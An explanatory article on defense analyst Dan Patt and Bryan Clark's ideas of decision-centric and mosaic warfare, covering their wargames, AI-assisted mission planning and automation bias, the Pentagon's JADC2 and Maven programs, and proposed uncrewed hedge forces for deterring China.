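# Dan Patt on autonomy, decision-centric warfare and the Pentagon's adoption of AI

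## Dan Patt's career and the idea of decision-centric warfare

Dan Patt is an aerospace engineer and defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. He writes about how the United States military should use artificial intelligence and uncrewed vehicles. His usual co-author is Bryan Clark, a former Navy submariner who directs Hudson's Center for Defense Concepts and Technology. Clark co-wrote all eight essays on Patt's *Defense One* author page. They mainly argue that these technologies matter most when they give American commanders more workable choices than an opponent can counter, and that how the Pentagon sets requirements and budgets prevents this. They call the style of fighting they want decision-centric warfare.

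### Career

Patt studied aerospace engineering at the University of Michigan, where he earned a doctorate, and worked on uncrewed aircraft at Boeing. In 2012 he joined the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. According to his DARPA staff biography, the programs he managed there included ALIAS, an effort to automate part of a flight crew's work, and Gremlins, which developed small drones for launch from aircraft in flight. In 2016 he became deputy director of the agency's Strategic Technology Office, where he managed nearly $500 million a year in technology investments, according to his speaker profile for the Robotics Summit, an industry conference. He also launched DARPA's mosaic warfare initiative.

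From January 2018 he ran Vecna Robotics, a warehouse-robot company he had co-founded. He became a non-resident fellow at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), another Washington think tank, and later moved to Hudson. According to his Hudson Institute biography, *Dan Patt*, he also supports strategy at STR, a defense technology company, and the automation and technology investment practice of Thomas H. Lee Partners, a private-equity firm. Those jobs give him practical knowledge of the field and a stake in where defense money goes.

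The main statement of Patt's ideas is *Mosaic Warfare*, by Clark, Patt and the operations researcher Harrison Schramm (2020). CSBA published the study and DARPA sponsored it. John Paschkewitz, the DARPA official who managed it, worked in the office where Patt had been deputy director. DARPA was therefore paying for an assessment of a concept it sponsored, and Patt, who had launched the concept, helped to write the assessment, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

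### What "decision-centric" means

Clark, Patt and Schramm describe an American military that plans to win by attrition, destroying enemy units until the enemy can no longer fight. In decision-centric warfare, a commander tries to win by making faster and better decisions than the enemy and by degrading the enemy's decisions. Destroying enemy forces is still a means of doing this, but it is not the aim.

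The mechanism comes from the military theorist John Boyd, who divided a commander's work into a loop of four steps: observe the forces in play, orient (work out what the enemy is doing and why), decide, and act. Clark and colleagues target the enemy's orientation. They think commercial satellites and cheap sensors make it almost impossible to stop an enemy from observing, but an enemy who can see every ship may still not know which ones matter or what they are about to do. The goal is to present the enemy with dilemmas, which they define as situations in which the enemy judges every feasible choice to be undesirable because it risks losses or leads away from the objective. A force does well when it imposes many distinct dilemmas quickly.

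This is close to maneuver warfare, and Clark, Patt and Schramm acknowledge drawing on it. Maneuver warfare works by dislocation, which means keeping the enemy from reaching an objective on time, and by disruption, which means attacking whatever the enemy's campaign most depends on. In an April 2019 essay, they called their idea "Decision Maneuver". They add a force made of many small units, and software that can assemble those units into plans faster than a human staff could. In *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, which he wrote alone for a December 2021 symposium, Clark also distinguished the two ideas by scope. Maneuver warfare concerns battles and campaigns, whereas he wants the same advantage in choices about national strategy and in the years before a confrontation, when each side is developing equipment.

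Decision-centric warfare breaks more sharply with network-centric warfare, the Pentagon's concept of the late 1990s and 2000s. That concept assumes central control by a senior commander who sees the whole theater and can reliably communicate with every unit in it. Clark and Patt expect a capable enemy to jam those communications. In their 2021 Breaking Defense article, *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War*, they called connecting every sensor with every shooter across a theater a "flawed goal" and pointed out that the Pentagon had already tried and failed to do this once. They propose that each commander control the forces he or she can reach at the time, an arrangement they call context-centric command, control and communications (C3).

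Mosaic warfare is DARPA's version of decision-centric warfare, in which commanders combine many small, simple units for one task and quickly recombine them for the next. In *Mosaic Warfare*, an article with the same title as the CSBA report, Jensen and Paschkewitz (2019) explain the name by comparing today's forces to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece fits only its matching neighbor, whereas a mosaic tile can go beside any other. The pieces are the links of a kill chain, the sequence from sensor through decision to weapon or jammer that produces one effect on a target. A warship that finds, chooses and shoots at its own target contains a complete chain. Militaries have since learned to let one unit find a target for another, usually through connections that engineers fixed in advance. In a mosaic force, the links can change after the operation has begun, so a drone sent out as a sensor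 may end up as a decoy or a radio relay.

All of this is meant to increase what Clark and Patt call optionality, the number and variety of workable courses of action open to a commander. A course of action is a proposed plan that states which units do which tasks, and how. Having more options is supposed to make an American commander more likely to find a good one quickly, while the opposing commander has to assess and prepare for all of them. According to Acquisition Talk's *Optionality* (2021), Clark said at a Hudson event in March 2021 that optionality has two sources. One is the design of the force, and the other is command and control, the process by which commanders decide what forces should do and direct them in doing it. The rest of this section covers the design of the force.

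### The case for smaller units

The 2020 report starts from the premise that the United States has lost its monopoly on the stealth aircraft, precision weapons and long-range communications that gave it an edge late in the Cold War. China and Russia now have them too. Both countries would also fight close to home, over Taiwan or the Baltic states, and could seize their objective before American reinforcements arrived. Buying more of the same equipment is a poor answer because the cost of crewing and maintaining it has climbed steeply, and the force has shrunk even as budgets grew. This is probably the easiest premise to accept, but it supports a change of approach without establishing which one.

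The second premise is that America's multi-mission platforms are too few and too predictable. A multi-mission platform, such as a destroyer, is a ship, aircraft or formation that carries its own sensors, command systems and weapons. Because each one is expensive, the military owns few of them and has to tie down other units to guard them. An enemy can also learn how they operate. China's army has built a doctrine, System Destruction Warfare, around attacking the known components and links of American forces. Multi-mission platforms also age badly. During the thirty years it took to develop the F-22 fighter, Russia fielded six generations of the air defenses it was meant to face. Clark and colleagues admit that a simple modular system will always be quicker to update than a multi-mission fighter, but they see that as the lesson of the comparison. In its 2020 budget the Pentagon put more than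 $100 billion into crewed multi-mission ships and aircraft, about twenty times what it spent on smaller uncrewed systems.

The report then argues that smaller units can combine in more ways. In its naval example, one frigate and several uncrewed surface vessels replace a group of three destroyers. In the air, a group of drones and missiles directed by one fighter could replace a second fighter. If an enemy has ballistic missiles to keep aircraft carriers at a distance, the strike can come instead from drones, or from missiles aboard uncrewed vessels and submarines. The report doesn't propose scrapping the existing fleet. For its wargames, about $100 billion of a projected $2.3 trillion in procurement through 2035 was moved into smaller units. According to the report, large crewed ships would still be needed for long deployments, work in safer waters and reassuring allies, who are used to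 seeing them.

The argument depends most on its last step, that more combinations make the enemy slower and more confused, and this step has the least evidence. One historical case the authors offer is the Second World War, where Allied deception and jamming kept German fighters and submarines from reaching their targets in time, which they call "virtual attrition". But their 2019 essay credits the American victory in that war largely to mass production, which let the United States outproduce its enemies "in a war of attrition". Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest that confusing the enemy worked well for the side that was also building more ships and bombers.

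### The complexity score

To quantify the idea, Clark and colleagues gave each force package in their wargames a complexity score. They counted the kill chains, or combinations of sensor, command node and weapon, that the units could form and took the natural logarithm of the count. If a force has *s* sensors, *c* command nodes and *w* weapons, and any of them can work with any other, it has *s* × *c* × *w* possible kill chains, and its score is ln(*s* × *c* × *w*). The logarithm keeps large counts manageable because multiplying the number of chains by ten adds only about 2.3 to the score.

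The following figures are illustrative. They apply the method to simple invented forces and are not the report's data.

| Force | Possible kill chains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three destroyers, each using only its own equipment | 3 | 1.1 |
| Three destroyers, any sensor, command node and weapon linked | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 3.3 |
| One frigate, three sensor boats, three weapon boats, all linked | 4 × 1 × 4 = 16 | 2.8 |
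| One frigate, six sensor boats, six weapon boats, all linked | 7 × 1 × 7 = 49 | 3.9 |

The score rises from 3 to 27 without any small boats, because the same three destroyers can now pass targets and orders to one another. They then outscore the frigate with its six boats. Small vessels score higher only when there are a lot of them. Clark and colleagues anticipate part of this. They agree that interchangeable destroyers would in theory create complexity, but answer that in practice destroyers cost too much to be numerous, keep all their links in one hull and need protection. That is a fair reply about numbers, but much of the gain still depends on interoperability, which they concede is "a significant challenge" because American forces use many incompatible communications standards. They hope that radio gateways and STITCHES, DARPA software that translates between systems, will help. Jamming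 would also lower the score. If the frigate in the third row loses contact with two of its three sensor boats, its 16 chains become 8.

The frigate is also the only command node in that force, so sinking it leaves no chains, whereas three linked destroyers still have 8 after losing one ship. The report's remedy is to spread command through the force. If two of the small boats could also exercise command, the third row would rise from 16 chains to 48. But according to another part of the report, small units may lack the communications and living space to carry commanders and their staffs. The remedy therefore depends largely on whether software can do the staff's work.

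The score cannot measure the quality of a chain. A weak radar paired with a short-range missile counts for as much as a destroyer's best equipment. The score also ignores variety, which is half of the definition of optionality. If all 49 chains end in the same type of missile, one good defense against that missile defeats them all. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online journal of defense analysis, the Pentagon has reduced "decision advantage" to closing kill chains faster, which is a small part of what commanders decide. That criticism is of the wider field, but it could also be made of a measure that counts kill chains.

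### An enemy who shoots anyway

An enemy might respond to confusion by firing at everything it can see. The 2020 report argues that an enemy who cannot tell which units matter must either attack most of them or take time to find out, and that both options put it at a disadvantage. For the first option, the size of that disadvantage depends on prices. In the illustrative case, the enemy would face seven targets instead of three, and if its missiles are cheaper than the boats, it may accept that trade. It could also look for the frigate, which is larger than the boats around it and has people aboard.

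In the third of the report's wargames, the mosaic forces scored much higher on complexity, with their lower quartile above the conventional force's upper quartile. But a script controlled the enemy, and the report says the games did not determine whether complexity made enemy decisions any worse. Jensen and Paschkewitz, who favor the concept, offer some limited evidence from a tournament of thirty one-hour urban battles between small teams of officers, mostly students at Marine Corps University. Several teams found that their decoys and electronic feints worked only if the opponent understood the signals and reported them accurately. Large numbers of uncrewed systems also tended to overwhelm the small teams commanding them, a problem Clark and Patt propose to address with control software.

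Complexity may also be dangerous when it does work. The 2020 report acknowledges that an adversary could read an unclear American posture as preparation for an attack, or as weakness, and strike first. This is one reason the report favors keeping some large, familiar ships in forward areas.

### Range and endurance

Small units have to reach the fight and stay there. Clark and colleagues concede that small vessels carry less fuel, and that even the larger uncrewed ones may have few backup systems and nobody aboard to make repairs. They would compensate by fielding units in large numbers, resupplying them automatically and treating many as expendable. They would also use large crewed platforms to carry the small units forward.

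They fault other enthusiasts for describing swarms of small machines without explaining who would move and supply them. But their own wargames assumed the logistics problem was solved, and used scenarios that lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles, a fraction of the Pacific's width. If the small vessels need large ships to carry them, those ships are again few, valuable and worth attacking with missiles, which brings back part of the second premise. The design would then move the vulnerable platform farther from the enemy without removing it. That may still be worthwhile, but they call for more research on logistics, and until someone does it, the case for the design is weakest over long distances.

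### Ukraine and the attrition premise

The whole program is based on a forecast about the kind of war to expect. In January 2021, thirteen months before Russia invaded Ukraine, Clark and Patt argued that adversaries such as China's army were gaining ground through actions short of war and were less likely to start a large, high-intensity conflict. Later that year, in the Hudson Institute report *Advancing Decision-Centric Warfare*, they and Timothy Walton wrote that attrition "is receding" as a way to achieve national security objectives.

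Clark and Patt published *Russia Is Teaching a Master Class in 'Decision-Centric' Warfare* in Defense One in late January 2022, when Russian troops were massed on Ukraine's border. The essay set out their theory before the war that went on to test it. They argued that Moscow had built up more options than Ukraine and its supporters could counter. If Western arms made an attack in the Donbas harder, Russia could strike at Kyiv with help from Belarus; if the West imposed financial sanctions, Russia could interfere with undersea cables; if talks dragged on, it could use its proxies. Opponents would have to spread their efforts or guess. Against smaller countries, they added, the threat of attack "can be enough to coerce or compel".

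Ukraine did not yield to the threat, and Russia's attack on Kyiv failed. The war was supposed to last three days. More than three years into it, Seiffert (2025) placed it among the many wars of attrition that began with hopes of a quick victory. CNA (2025), an American defense research organization, lists among the war's results the failure of Russia's strike campaign to break Ukrainian will and a loss of credibility for Russian threats to escalate. Russia had many options on paper, but the ones it tried did not work. The complexity score has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

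Russia's failure in Ukraine is weak evidence about the mosaic forces Clark and Patt advocate, because Russia did not invade with such a force. Critics who draw on the war mostly target maneuver warfare in general. In RUSI's *The Attritional Art of War* (2024), Alex Vershinin tells Western governments to prepare for a protracted war of attrition instead of maneuver. He thinks the outcome of such wars depends on the industrial capacity to replace losses and the territorial depth to absorb defeats. *Digging Into The Future*, an essay on NATO doctrine, goes further, arguing that resilience and sacrifice have often mattered more in Ukraine than technology or tactical ingenuity. If these critics are right, a commander's options shrink as shells and soldiers run out, however cleverly software combines them.

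Others see the same war as support for the concept. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* ties Ukrainian battlefield success closely to mosaic principles: dispersed uncrewed systems, software that links sensors to weapons, initiative for junior leaders, and quick adaptation. The two views are partly compatible, because Ukraine has used cheap, recombinable systems to great effect, largely to destroy Russian soldiers and equipment. The war is therefore fairly good evidence for the force design that Clark and Patt recommend, but it counts rather strongly against the idea that such a force can win without wearing the enemy down. Their later work leans toward the better-supported part of the concept. In *The Quick and the Dead*, Clark, Crone and Patt (2026) treat adaptation in contact with the enemy as a driver of military advantage.

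Clark came closest to answering the question of attrition in a paper he wrote alone in December 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine. He expected decision-centric conflict to spread as more confrontations took place short of a fight for existence. When a government's survival is at stake, he wrote, its leaders are more likely to turn to attrition, and the lethality and survivability of individual units could then matter as much as decision-making. This fits Ukraine well but narrows the theory considerably. A Chinese invasion would put the survival of Taiwan's government at stake, so by Clark's reasoning that war could also become one of attrition. Small, lightly protected vessels would then be at a disadvantage unless the United States could keep replacing them.

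## Human command, machine control and the wargames that tested them

A commander with dozens of small units has far more to direct than one with three destroyers, and a small vessel has no room for a planning staff. Clark and colleagues therefore have people decide what the force should do and use software to work out how. This software, a machine-enabled control system, matches available units to a commander's tasks.

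### From task order to plan

The process in the 2020 report has six steps:

1. The commander settles on an overall approach and enters task orders. In the wargames, an order gave the nature of the task, its place, timing and priority, and the risk the commander would accept. The commander also enters an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness.
2. The software lists the units that the commander can reach, and the commander chooses which of them to offer.
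3. Those units "bid" for the tasks. A bid is a set of data about the unit's position, speed, condition and equipment, and it counts for more if the unit is well placed to do the job.
4. The software assigns units, models how they would fare, and proposes one or more courses of action.
5. The commander picks one, or changes the task orders and runs the software again.
6. The staff send out the orders. Later, the software might send them itself.

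Clark and colleagues compare the bidding to Uber, which assigns each ride to a driver whose car is suitable and close by. The comparison works for the matching, but Uber doesn't have to operate while an enemy jams its drivers' phones, and it can learn from a huge number of completed trips.

In the wargames, the software filled tasks in order of priority, which can produce a poor plan. In an invented example, a jamming drone has a 90 percent chance of success at the first task and an 80 percent chance at the second, while a decoy has chances of 85 and 10 percent. If the software gives the first task the best unit, the drone, the decoy is left with the second, and the chances of success are 90 and 10 percent. Swapping the two units gives 85 and 80 percent. A real system would have to compare whole plans, which is why the modeling in step 4 matters so much.

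The software could also examine combinations that a human staff would not have time to consider. Clark and colleagues accept that some of these plans may have a lower chance of success on paper than standard tactics, but think they could do better in practice because the enemy would not expect them. It is hard to see how the software would calculate the effect of surprise. Because a detailed physics model may take minutes when the commander has only seconds, they suggest using machine learning to compare a proposed plan with past operations. But they note that there will be little data on, for example, jamming an air-defense radar, and that some of it will come from simulated radars. The predictions will probably be least reliable for the plans the software is meant to contribute, which are unusual ones against an enemy the United States has never fought.

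Clark and Patt suggest in *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command* that the software start from "playbooks" of earlier real or simulated operations and adapt one to the mission. That should be faster, though it also makes the plans more like earlier ones.

### Command after the enemy jams the radios

Military planners usually decide who commands whom and then try to build a network to support it. Context-centric C3 instead starts with the available communications and assigns command to fit them. When jamming splits a force, the software divides it into cells, each under a commander who can communicate with everyone in it. Units relay messages from neighbor to neighbor until they arrive. When cells are out of contact, the software in each one predicts what the others are doing.

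Clark and Patt want mission command, in which senior leaders state their intent and leave the method to subordinates, to be the normal way of working. American units now fall back on it when they lose touch with headquarters. They argue that a distant headquarters has to choose several steps ahead in case it loses contact, whereas a commander on the spot can wait and decide with fresher information. This is probably their most persuasive use of optionality, because it doesn't depend on guessing what will confuse the enemy. The weakness of mission command, according to the 2020 report, is that a junior officer with no staff may decide badly or resort to habits the enemy can predict. The software is supposed to make up for the missing staff.

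Clark and colleagues have two rules for drawing the cells. Each commander should be able to reach all of his or her units, and related tasks should stay under one commander. If jamming cuts through the middle of a set of related tasks, no arrangement satisfies both rules. The software draws the boundaries and leaves out units that are too hard to reach. Deciding which officer leads which forces is a fairly large part of command, so "human command and machine control" oversimplifies the division of labor a little.

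They distinguish more firmly between narrow and general AI. Their system would use narrow AI to predict how well a plan would accomplish tasks set by a person. General AI, in their example, would decide what tasks to do, write its own orders and approve the plan. The distinction in this example depends on what people allow the software to do. A very capable model that only plans assigned tasks would still count as narrow, and a commander could make it general by changing its permissions.

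Clark, Patt and Schramm write that their focus "is not on automating warfare" but on combining people, AI and older kinds of automation. They treat autonomy as a matter of how people divide authority between themselves and machines. They want to keep humans in command because people add flexibility and creative insight to the speed and scale of machines. This argument is based on military performance, not safety or moral responsibility, and it would weaken if software became better than officers at devising operations.

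### The three wargames

CSBA tested the concept in three wargames set in about 2035. In the first, an American task force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an overthrow. In the second, a regional power attacked American allies, and the scenario included a hostage rescue and a search for nuclear material. In the third and hardest, the task force had to degrade a complex of radars, air defenses and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya during a larger war across the Indian Ocean.

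Each game compared two American teams with forces of roughly equal capability. The Traditional team had the forces that the Pentagon's current plans would produce, and it planned by hand. The Mosaic team had a command cell and three planning cells, which used a simplified version of the control system that offered three courses of action each turn. The enemy followed a script that the game's controllers could adjust. The outcomes came from a deterministic model, which always gives the same result for the same moves.

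In the third game, both teams chose to launch many rapid attacks at once, but only the Mosaic team achieved its objective. It first spread its forces across the theater and accepted heavy losses, mostly of small or uncrewed units. It then massed against the main missile sites, and afterward spread out again to stop the enemy from recovering. The Traditional team also began with simultaneous attacks, but it lost expensive units it could not spare and had to attack its targets one after another. It was still hunting missile launchers in the last phase. The Mosaic team lost more units, but its losses cost less than a third as much as the Traditional team's.

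This result supports using cheap units, which let a commander take risks that would be reckless with a destroyer. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the concept, partly because the Mosaic team had both a different force and different software. Clark and colleagues attribute much of the team's speed to the software, whose plans the players considered "85 percent solutions" that needed only fine-tuning. They suggest that the Traditional team might also have planned faster with a modeling tool. In the third game, the Traditional team narrowed the gap in simultaneous actions without new equipment, largely because returning players let subordinate units act on their own. That benefit shrank once fighting made detailed tactics more important, and the team spent so long planning its fifth turn that it had no time for a sixth. Adding a team with traditional ships and the control software would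 have shown how much of the Mosaic advantage came from the ships.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge most of the other limits. The Mosaic side had more people, which may explain some of its extra activity, although they point out that a smaller team also spends less time reaching agreement. Besides logistics, they assumed that engineers had already solved communications, AI control and autonomous vehicles. The games included jamming, for instance, but any Mosaic units still in contact could exchange data. These assumptions favored the mosaic force because it depends on all four technologies more than a traditional one does. They are reasonable for testing whether the concept would be worth having, but they can't show that anyone could build it. The model was also deterministic, so it could not show how widely outcomes would vary when the Mosaic team deliberately ran operations with a low chance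 of success.

The most serious gap is that the enemy was scripted, because decision-centric warfare is mainly a theory about the enemy's decisions. The Mosaic team won by destroying radars and missiles sooner and at lower cost, and confusing the enemy may have played no part. As in Ukraine, the evidence is stronger for the equipment than for the theory of victory.

### Trust and automation bias

The games were also meant to test whether commanders could trust the software's plans. Clark and colleagues report that players quickly accepted the system and most of its proposals, usually "without significant question or analysis". They attribute this lack of scrutiny to the game's simplicity. It could also be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own judgment or other evidence should raise doubts.

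There is some evidence of real trust. Players learned how the system worked by changing the task priorities and the estimates of enemy strength and watching how the plans changed. They often questioned unusual combinations of units, and some asked for details that the software could not supply. But they also relied on a "figure of merit" that the software attached to each plan, which was not a true measure of what the force could do. The software also lacked the modeling that a real system would use to tell a good plan from a bad one.

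The rules also made players more likely to accept the software's plans. A player who rejected every plan could not write one by hand and had to revise the task orders and run the software again. Clark and colleagues wanted to keep commanders from falling back on predictable habits, which is a sensible aim in an experiment. In a war, an officer who spotted a flaw would have to reword the order until the software happened to fix it. The rule also makes the acceptance rate a poor measure of trust, because rejecting the plans took more time than accepting one. Planting some bad plans among the good ones would have been a better test, but the report describes no such test.

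Clark and colleagues propose two main remedies. First, the software would explain its plans by showing what communications they need, how the units would move, and how much each unit contributes. Second, commanders would delegate gradually, checking recommendations closely at first and handing over more as the software builds up a record of success. Both would help, but they seem better at winning acceptance than at catching errors. One stated purpose of showing each unit's contribution is to make commanders less inclined to break up the packages the software has assembled. The record of success would have to come mostly from exercises and simulations, since wars with major powers are rare. The checking would often fall to very junior leaders with minimal staff and little time.

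Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025) argue in *Modernizing Military Decision-Making* that the Pentagon has modernized control when it should have focused on command. They define command as making decisions and ordering action, and control as directing and monitoring what follows. Striking a target may depend on a handful of conditions, they write, whereas committing a reserve force or ordering an amphibious landing can depend on hundreds. CNAS's *More than Half the Battle* (2021) likewise treats command decision-making as a military need alongside better information systems. The criticism applies in part to the 2020 design, which helps commanders much more with carrying out tasks than with choosing them. But Quinn and colleagues, who work at US European Command, also want AI to generate and compare courses of action, and to start issuing orders once a commander has approved one. Their approach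 would run into the same problem of uncritical approval.

### The argument over JADC2

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across the military services. *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare*, a 2021 Hudson report by Clark, Patt and Walton, describes their alternative. In *The Take*, a Hudson video series, Clark presented the approach as an answer to "gray-zone" confrontations, which stop short of open war. At a Hudson event with Patt in March 2021, which Acquisition Talk quoted, Clark contrasted it with "forecast-centric" planning, in which commanders choose a course of action early, give it the resources it needs and send the rest elsewhere. This planning is efficient as long as the forecast is right. In Breaking Defense, Clark and Patt asked for software that would also estimate how each course of action affects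 a commander's later options. The software used in the wargames did not do this.

Clark and Patt made their criticism more practical in 2022. In *The Pentagon Should Focus JADC2 on Warfighters, Not Service Equities*, they argued that synchronizing hundreds of military networks is too large a job, that universal standards set in advance are too rigid for war, and that units from different services usually don't work together until they reach the theater. They wanted the Pentagon to start with a few urgent problems facing Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct a war with China, and connect only the systems needed to solve them.

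Patt gave the engineering argument in April 2022 on *From the Crows' Nest*, the Association of Old Crows' electronic-warfare podcast. He cited Gall's Law, which holds that complex systems that work evolve from simpler systems that worked. He said cloud computing, for example, grew out of an attempt to run an online bookstore. He also proposed reversing the Pentagon's usual process, in which it builds an aircraft carrier and its planes separately and then connects them through interfaces specified in advance. Patt would first choose which systems a mission needs and then generate the software to link them. Clark's example was an F-35 fighter firing a missile, a satellite tracking the target and a Reaper drone checking the damage. Patt thought this approach could produce progress within a couple of years.

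In 2023 the Pentagon renamed JADC2 as CJADC2, adding "Combined" to signal that American forces fight alongside allies, as Demarest (2023) reported in *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a "minimum viable" version in February 2024, according to Demarest (2024) in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*. In an undated essay, *Joint Integration Emerging as the Solution for CJADC2*, Clark and Patt were much more favorable than before, writing that the program was advancing because it had begun to connect specific systems for specific problems. Hudson Institute's *Integrated by Mission—Federated for Execution*, a paper produced with an institute of the defense industry's trade association, was more critical, faulting CJADC2 for confusing the integration of forces with the connection of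 their networks and for lacking concrete objectives.

GAO (2025), the audit office of Congress, found that after six years the services were still working largely in isolation and without clear goals. This supports Clark and Patt's complaint that each service was pursuing its own priorities. But GAO's remedy, a department-wide framework to guide investment and measure progress, fits less well with their preference for bottom-up work. Clark and Patt could reply that they want combatant commanders, not the services, to set the problems, but someone would still have to decide between the commanders' competing requests.

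The Pentagon has since put the Maven Smart System at the center of the effort. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Maven as the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software platform, which combines many data feeds for intelligence and targeting, and identifies Palantir as its main software integrator. In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it stable funding, and by then every combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon planned to spend a little over $100 million on its joint command and control program in fiscal 2025 and has requested more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop (2026). By August it had named a new director for Maven, according to DefenseScoop's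 *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026), and officials had floated a single office for command and control software across the department.

In 2020 Clark, Patt and Schramm cited Project Maven, then a program for interpreting images, as an example of AI that merely speeds up existing practice. Maven has since grown from that narrow job into a platform for whole headquarters, roughly as Patt said successful systems do. Clark and Patt also called for command that still works when communications fail. Wide adoption by headquarters is little evidence that Maven provides this, because the test is what a junior commander can do with the software once jamming has cut off most of its data.

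## Hedge forces and deterring China

In an essay on CJADC2, Clark and Patt concede that stopping China's growing fleet of troop transports may take more long-range weapons than American forces can deploy, even with AI helping to direct them. They propose a hedge force, a specialized and largely uncrewed force built for one dangerous scenario, so that the Pentagon doesn't have to design the rest of the military around that scenario.

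### A separate force for Taiwan

Clark and Patt set out the idea in Hudson Institute's *Hedging Bets* (2024), which describes the present as a "post-dominance era", in which no realistic number of ships and aircraft would give the United States assured superiority over China in the western Pacific. China builds forces faster and can concentrate on a few opponents, while American forces have duties all over the world. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, which he wrote alone, Clark explains that the Navy could build a fleet for the hardest case and still have enough ships for everything else only while it was dominant.

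In *Use 'hedge forces' to break the Pentagon's force-structure death spiral* (Defense One, 2024), Clark and Patt write that the Pentagon has kept designing for the hardest case, an invasion of Taiwan, and that this has raised costs so much that the services retire more ships and aircraft than they buy. Yet the current generation is good enough for almost every other situation. If a separate force dealt with an invasion of Taiwan, the Pentagon could slow its purchases of new crewed designs and keep the troop formations, amphibious ships and aircraft it needs elsewhere.

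The Taiwan hedge force would work like a mobile minefield. Short-range drones, uncrewed boats and undersea vehicles would attack ships in narrow "kill boxes" along the island's coast. Examples include the Switchblade and Altius 700 drones, the Magura V5 boat that Ukraine used in the Black Sea, and the Speartooth, which could put a torpedo's worth of explosives under a hull. Clark and Patt don't expect these machines to sink the whole fleet, but damaged transports would slow the invasion, and the escorts would have to switch on their defenses, which would help distant American ships and aircraft find them. China would face heavier losses and could be less sure that its preparations against the usual American missile strikes would be enough.

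They estimate that buying and operating the force would cost about as much as two of the Navy's planned DDG(X) destroyers or one planned SSN(X) submarine, which is cheap if the force works. The best evidence that it might is Ukraine's campaign in the Black Sea, where uncrewed boats sank more than half a dozen Russian ships. But an invasion of Taiwan could involve hundreds of ships crossing within days. In *The Black Sea Blueprint for Taiwan*, Semenchenko, Carpenter and colleagues also caution that uncrewed boats don't replace a conventional navy, which is consistent with using them as a hedge.

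Clark and Patt think existing automation is adequate because the targets are slow and the area is small. Once people program the rules of engagement, the machines could operate without further human intervention. This leaves more to software than the 2020 design, in which a commander approved each plan. It also assumes the software can tell troop transports from merchant ships and decoys.

A force built for one scenario is also hard to reconcile with optionality. Clark had criticized planners for committing resources to a forecast, and a hedge force does that. The defense is that the commitment is small and leaves the general-purpose force freer. That argument becomes less convincing with each added hedge force, and Clark and Patt already suggest others for Russian submarines off the East Coast and for missile and drone attacks in the Middle East.

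### Denial and campaigning

Deterrence by denial means convincing an opponent that an attack will fail. Deterrence by punishment, as Defense Priorities (2025) defines it, means convincing the opponent that the costs will outweigh the gains. A force that attacks an invasion fleet sounds like denial, but Clark and Patt want the Pentagon to drop the concept. They gave their reasons in Defense One's *Six reasons the Pentagon should retire ‘deterrence by denial’* (2023):

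- The term is vague. It implies certain defeat for the attacker, but its advocates fall back on "uncertainty" when certain defeat looks infeasible.
- Pentagon budgets aim to persuade American officials and Congress that denial would work, when the audience that matters is in Beijing.
- Buying enough firepower to sink 350 ships in three days may just give China more of what it already prepares for.
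- Denial offers little against blockades, cyberattacks and other slow pressure.
- Inflicting huge losses quickly on a nuclear power could lead to catastrophic escalation, so American leaders might hold back, and the threat is less credible as a result.
- China can add targets more cheaply than the United States can add effective shots.

The points about escalation and cost are the most serious, and they also apply to some extent to a hedge force. War on the Rocks' *Kill ’Em All?* raises a similar concern that plans to destroy hundreds of ships in a few days could backfire. The charge of vagueness is weaker. A 2021 Atlantic Council case for denial quotes the analyst Michael Mazarr's definition, which includes making an attack "infeasible or unlikely to succeed". By that definition, a hedge force is a form of denial with a more modest standard of success. Clark and Patt also cite Russia's invasion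 of Ukraine as a failure of deterrence. But American leaders had ruled out sending troops, so the invasion is weak evidence of what a promise to fight would have achieved.

Their alternative is campaigning, a term they take from the 2022 National Defense Strategy. In Defense One's *The Pentagon Must ‘Campaign’ Against China, Not Hope for a Goal-Line Stand* (2022), they describe a planned series of exercises, deployments, demonstrations and new tactics that would make Chinese leaders doubt their chances and keep putting off an attack. *Campaigning to Dissuade*, a longer Hudson report by Clark and Patt, describes a repeating cycle. American forces do something unexpected, and intelligence agencies record how China's military reacts. Analysts use machine learning to estimate what worries its leaders, and planners use those estimates to choose the next action. The United States would also develop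 ways to disrupt Chinese sensors and communications, and prepare with allies for a long war so that Beijing could not count on a quick one. Hedge forces would give commanders unfamiliar capabilities to show in these campaigns.

Clark and Patt call measurement the most important part of campaigning, and without it they expect mere "demonstrations and showmanship". It is also the hardest part, because an outside observer couldn't tell whether Chinese leaders had postponed an invasion over an American exercise, a weak economy or doubts about their own generals. Clark and Patt write that submarines in the Barents Sea, Tomahawk missiles and the "Star Wars" program "arguably" kept Moscow off-balance in the Cold War. But NATO also had large armies and nuclear weapons in Europe at the time, and their effect is difficult to separate from that of the campaign.

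### Redesigning the Air Force

Clark's version for the Navy would move complexity from inside ships to the kill chains between them, according to Seapower (2025). The Air Force version is much more detailed. Clark and Patt's *Airpower for the Post-Dominance World* drew on a draft of it, and Walton and Patt's *Flipping the Script* (2026) gives the full design and tests it by simulation.

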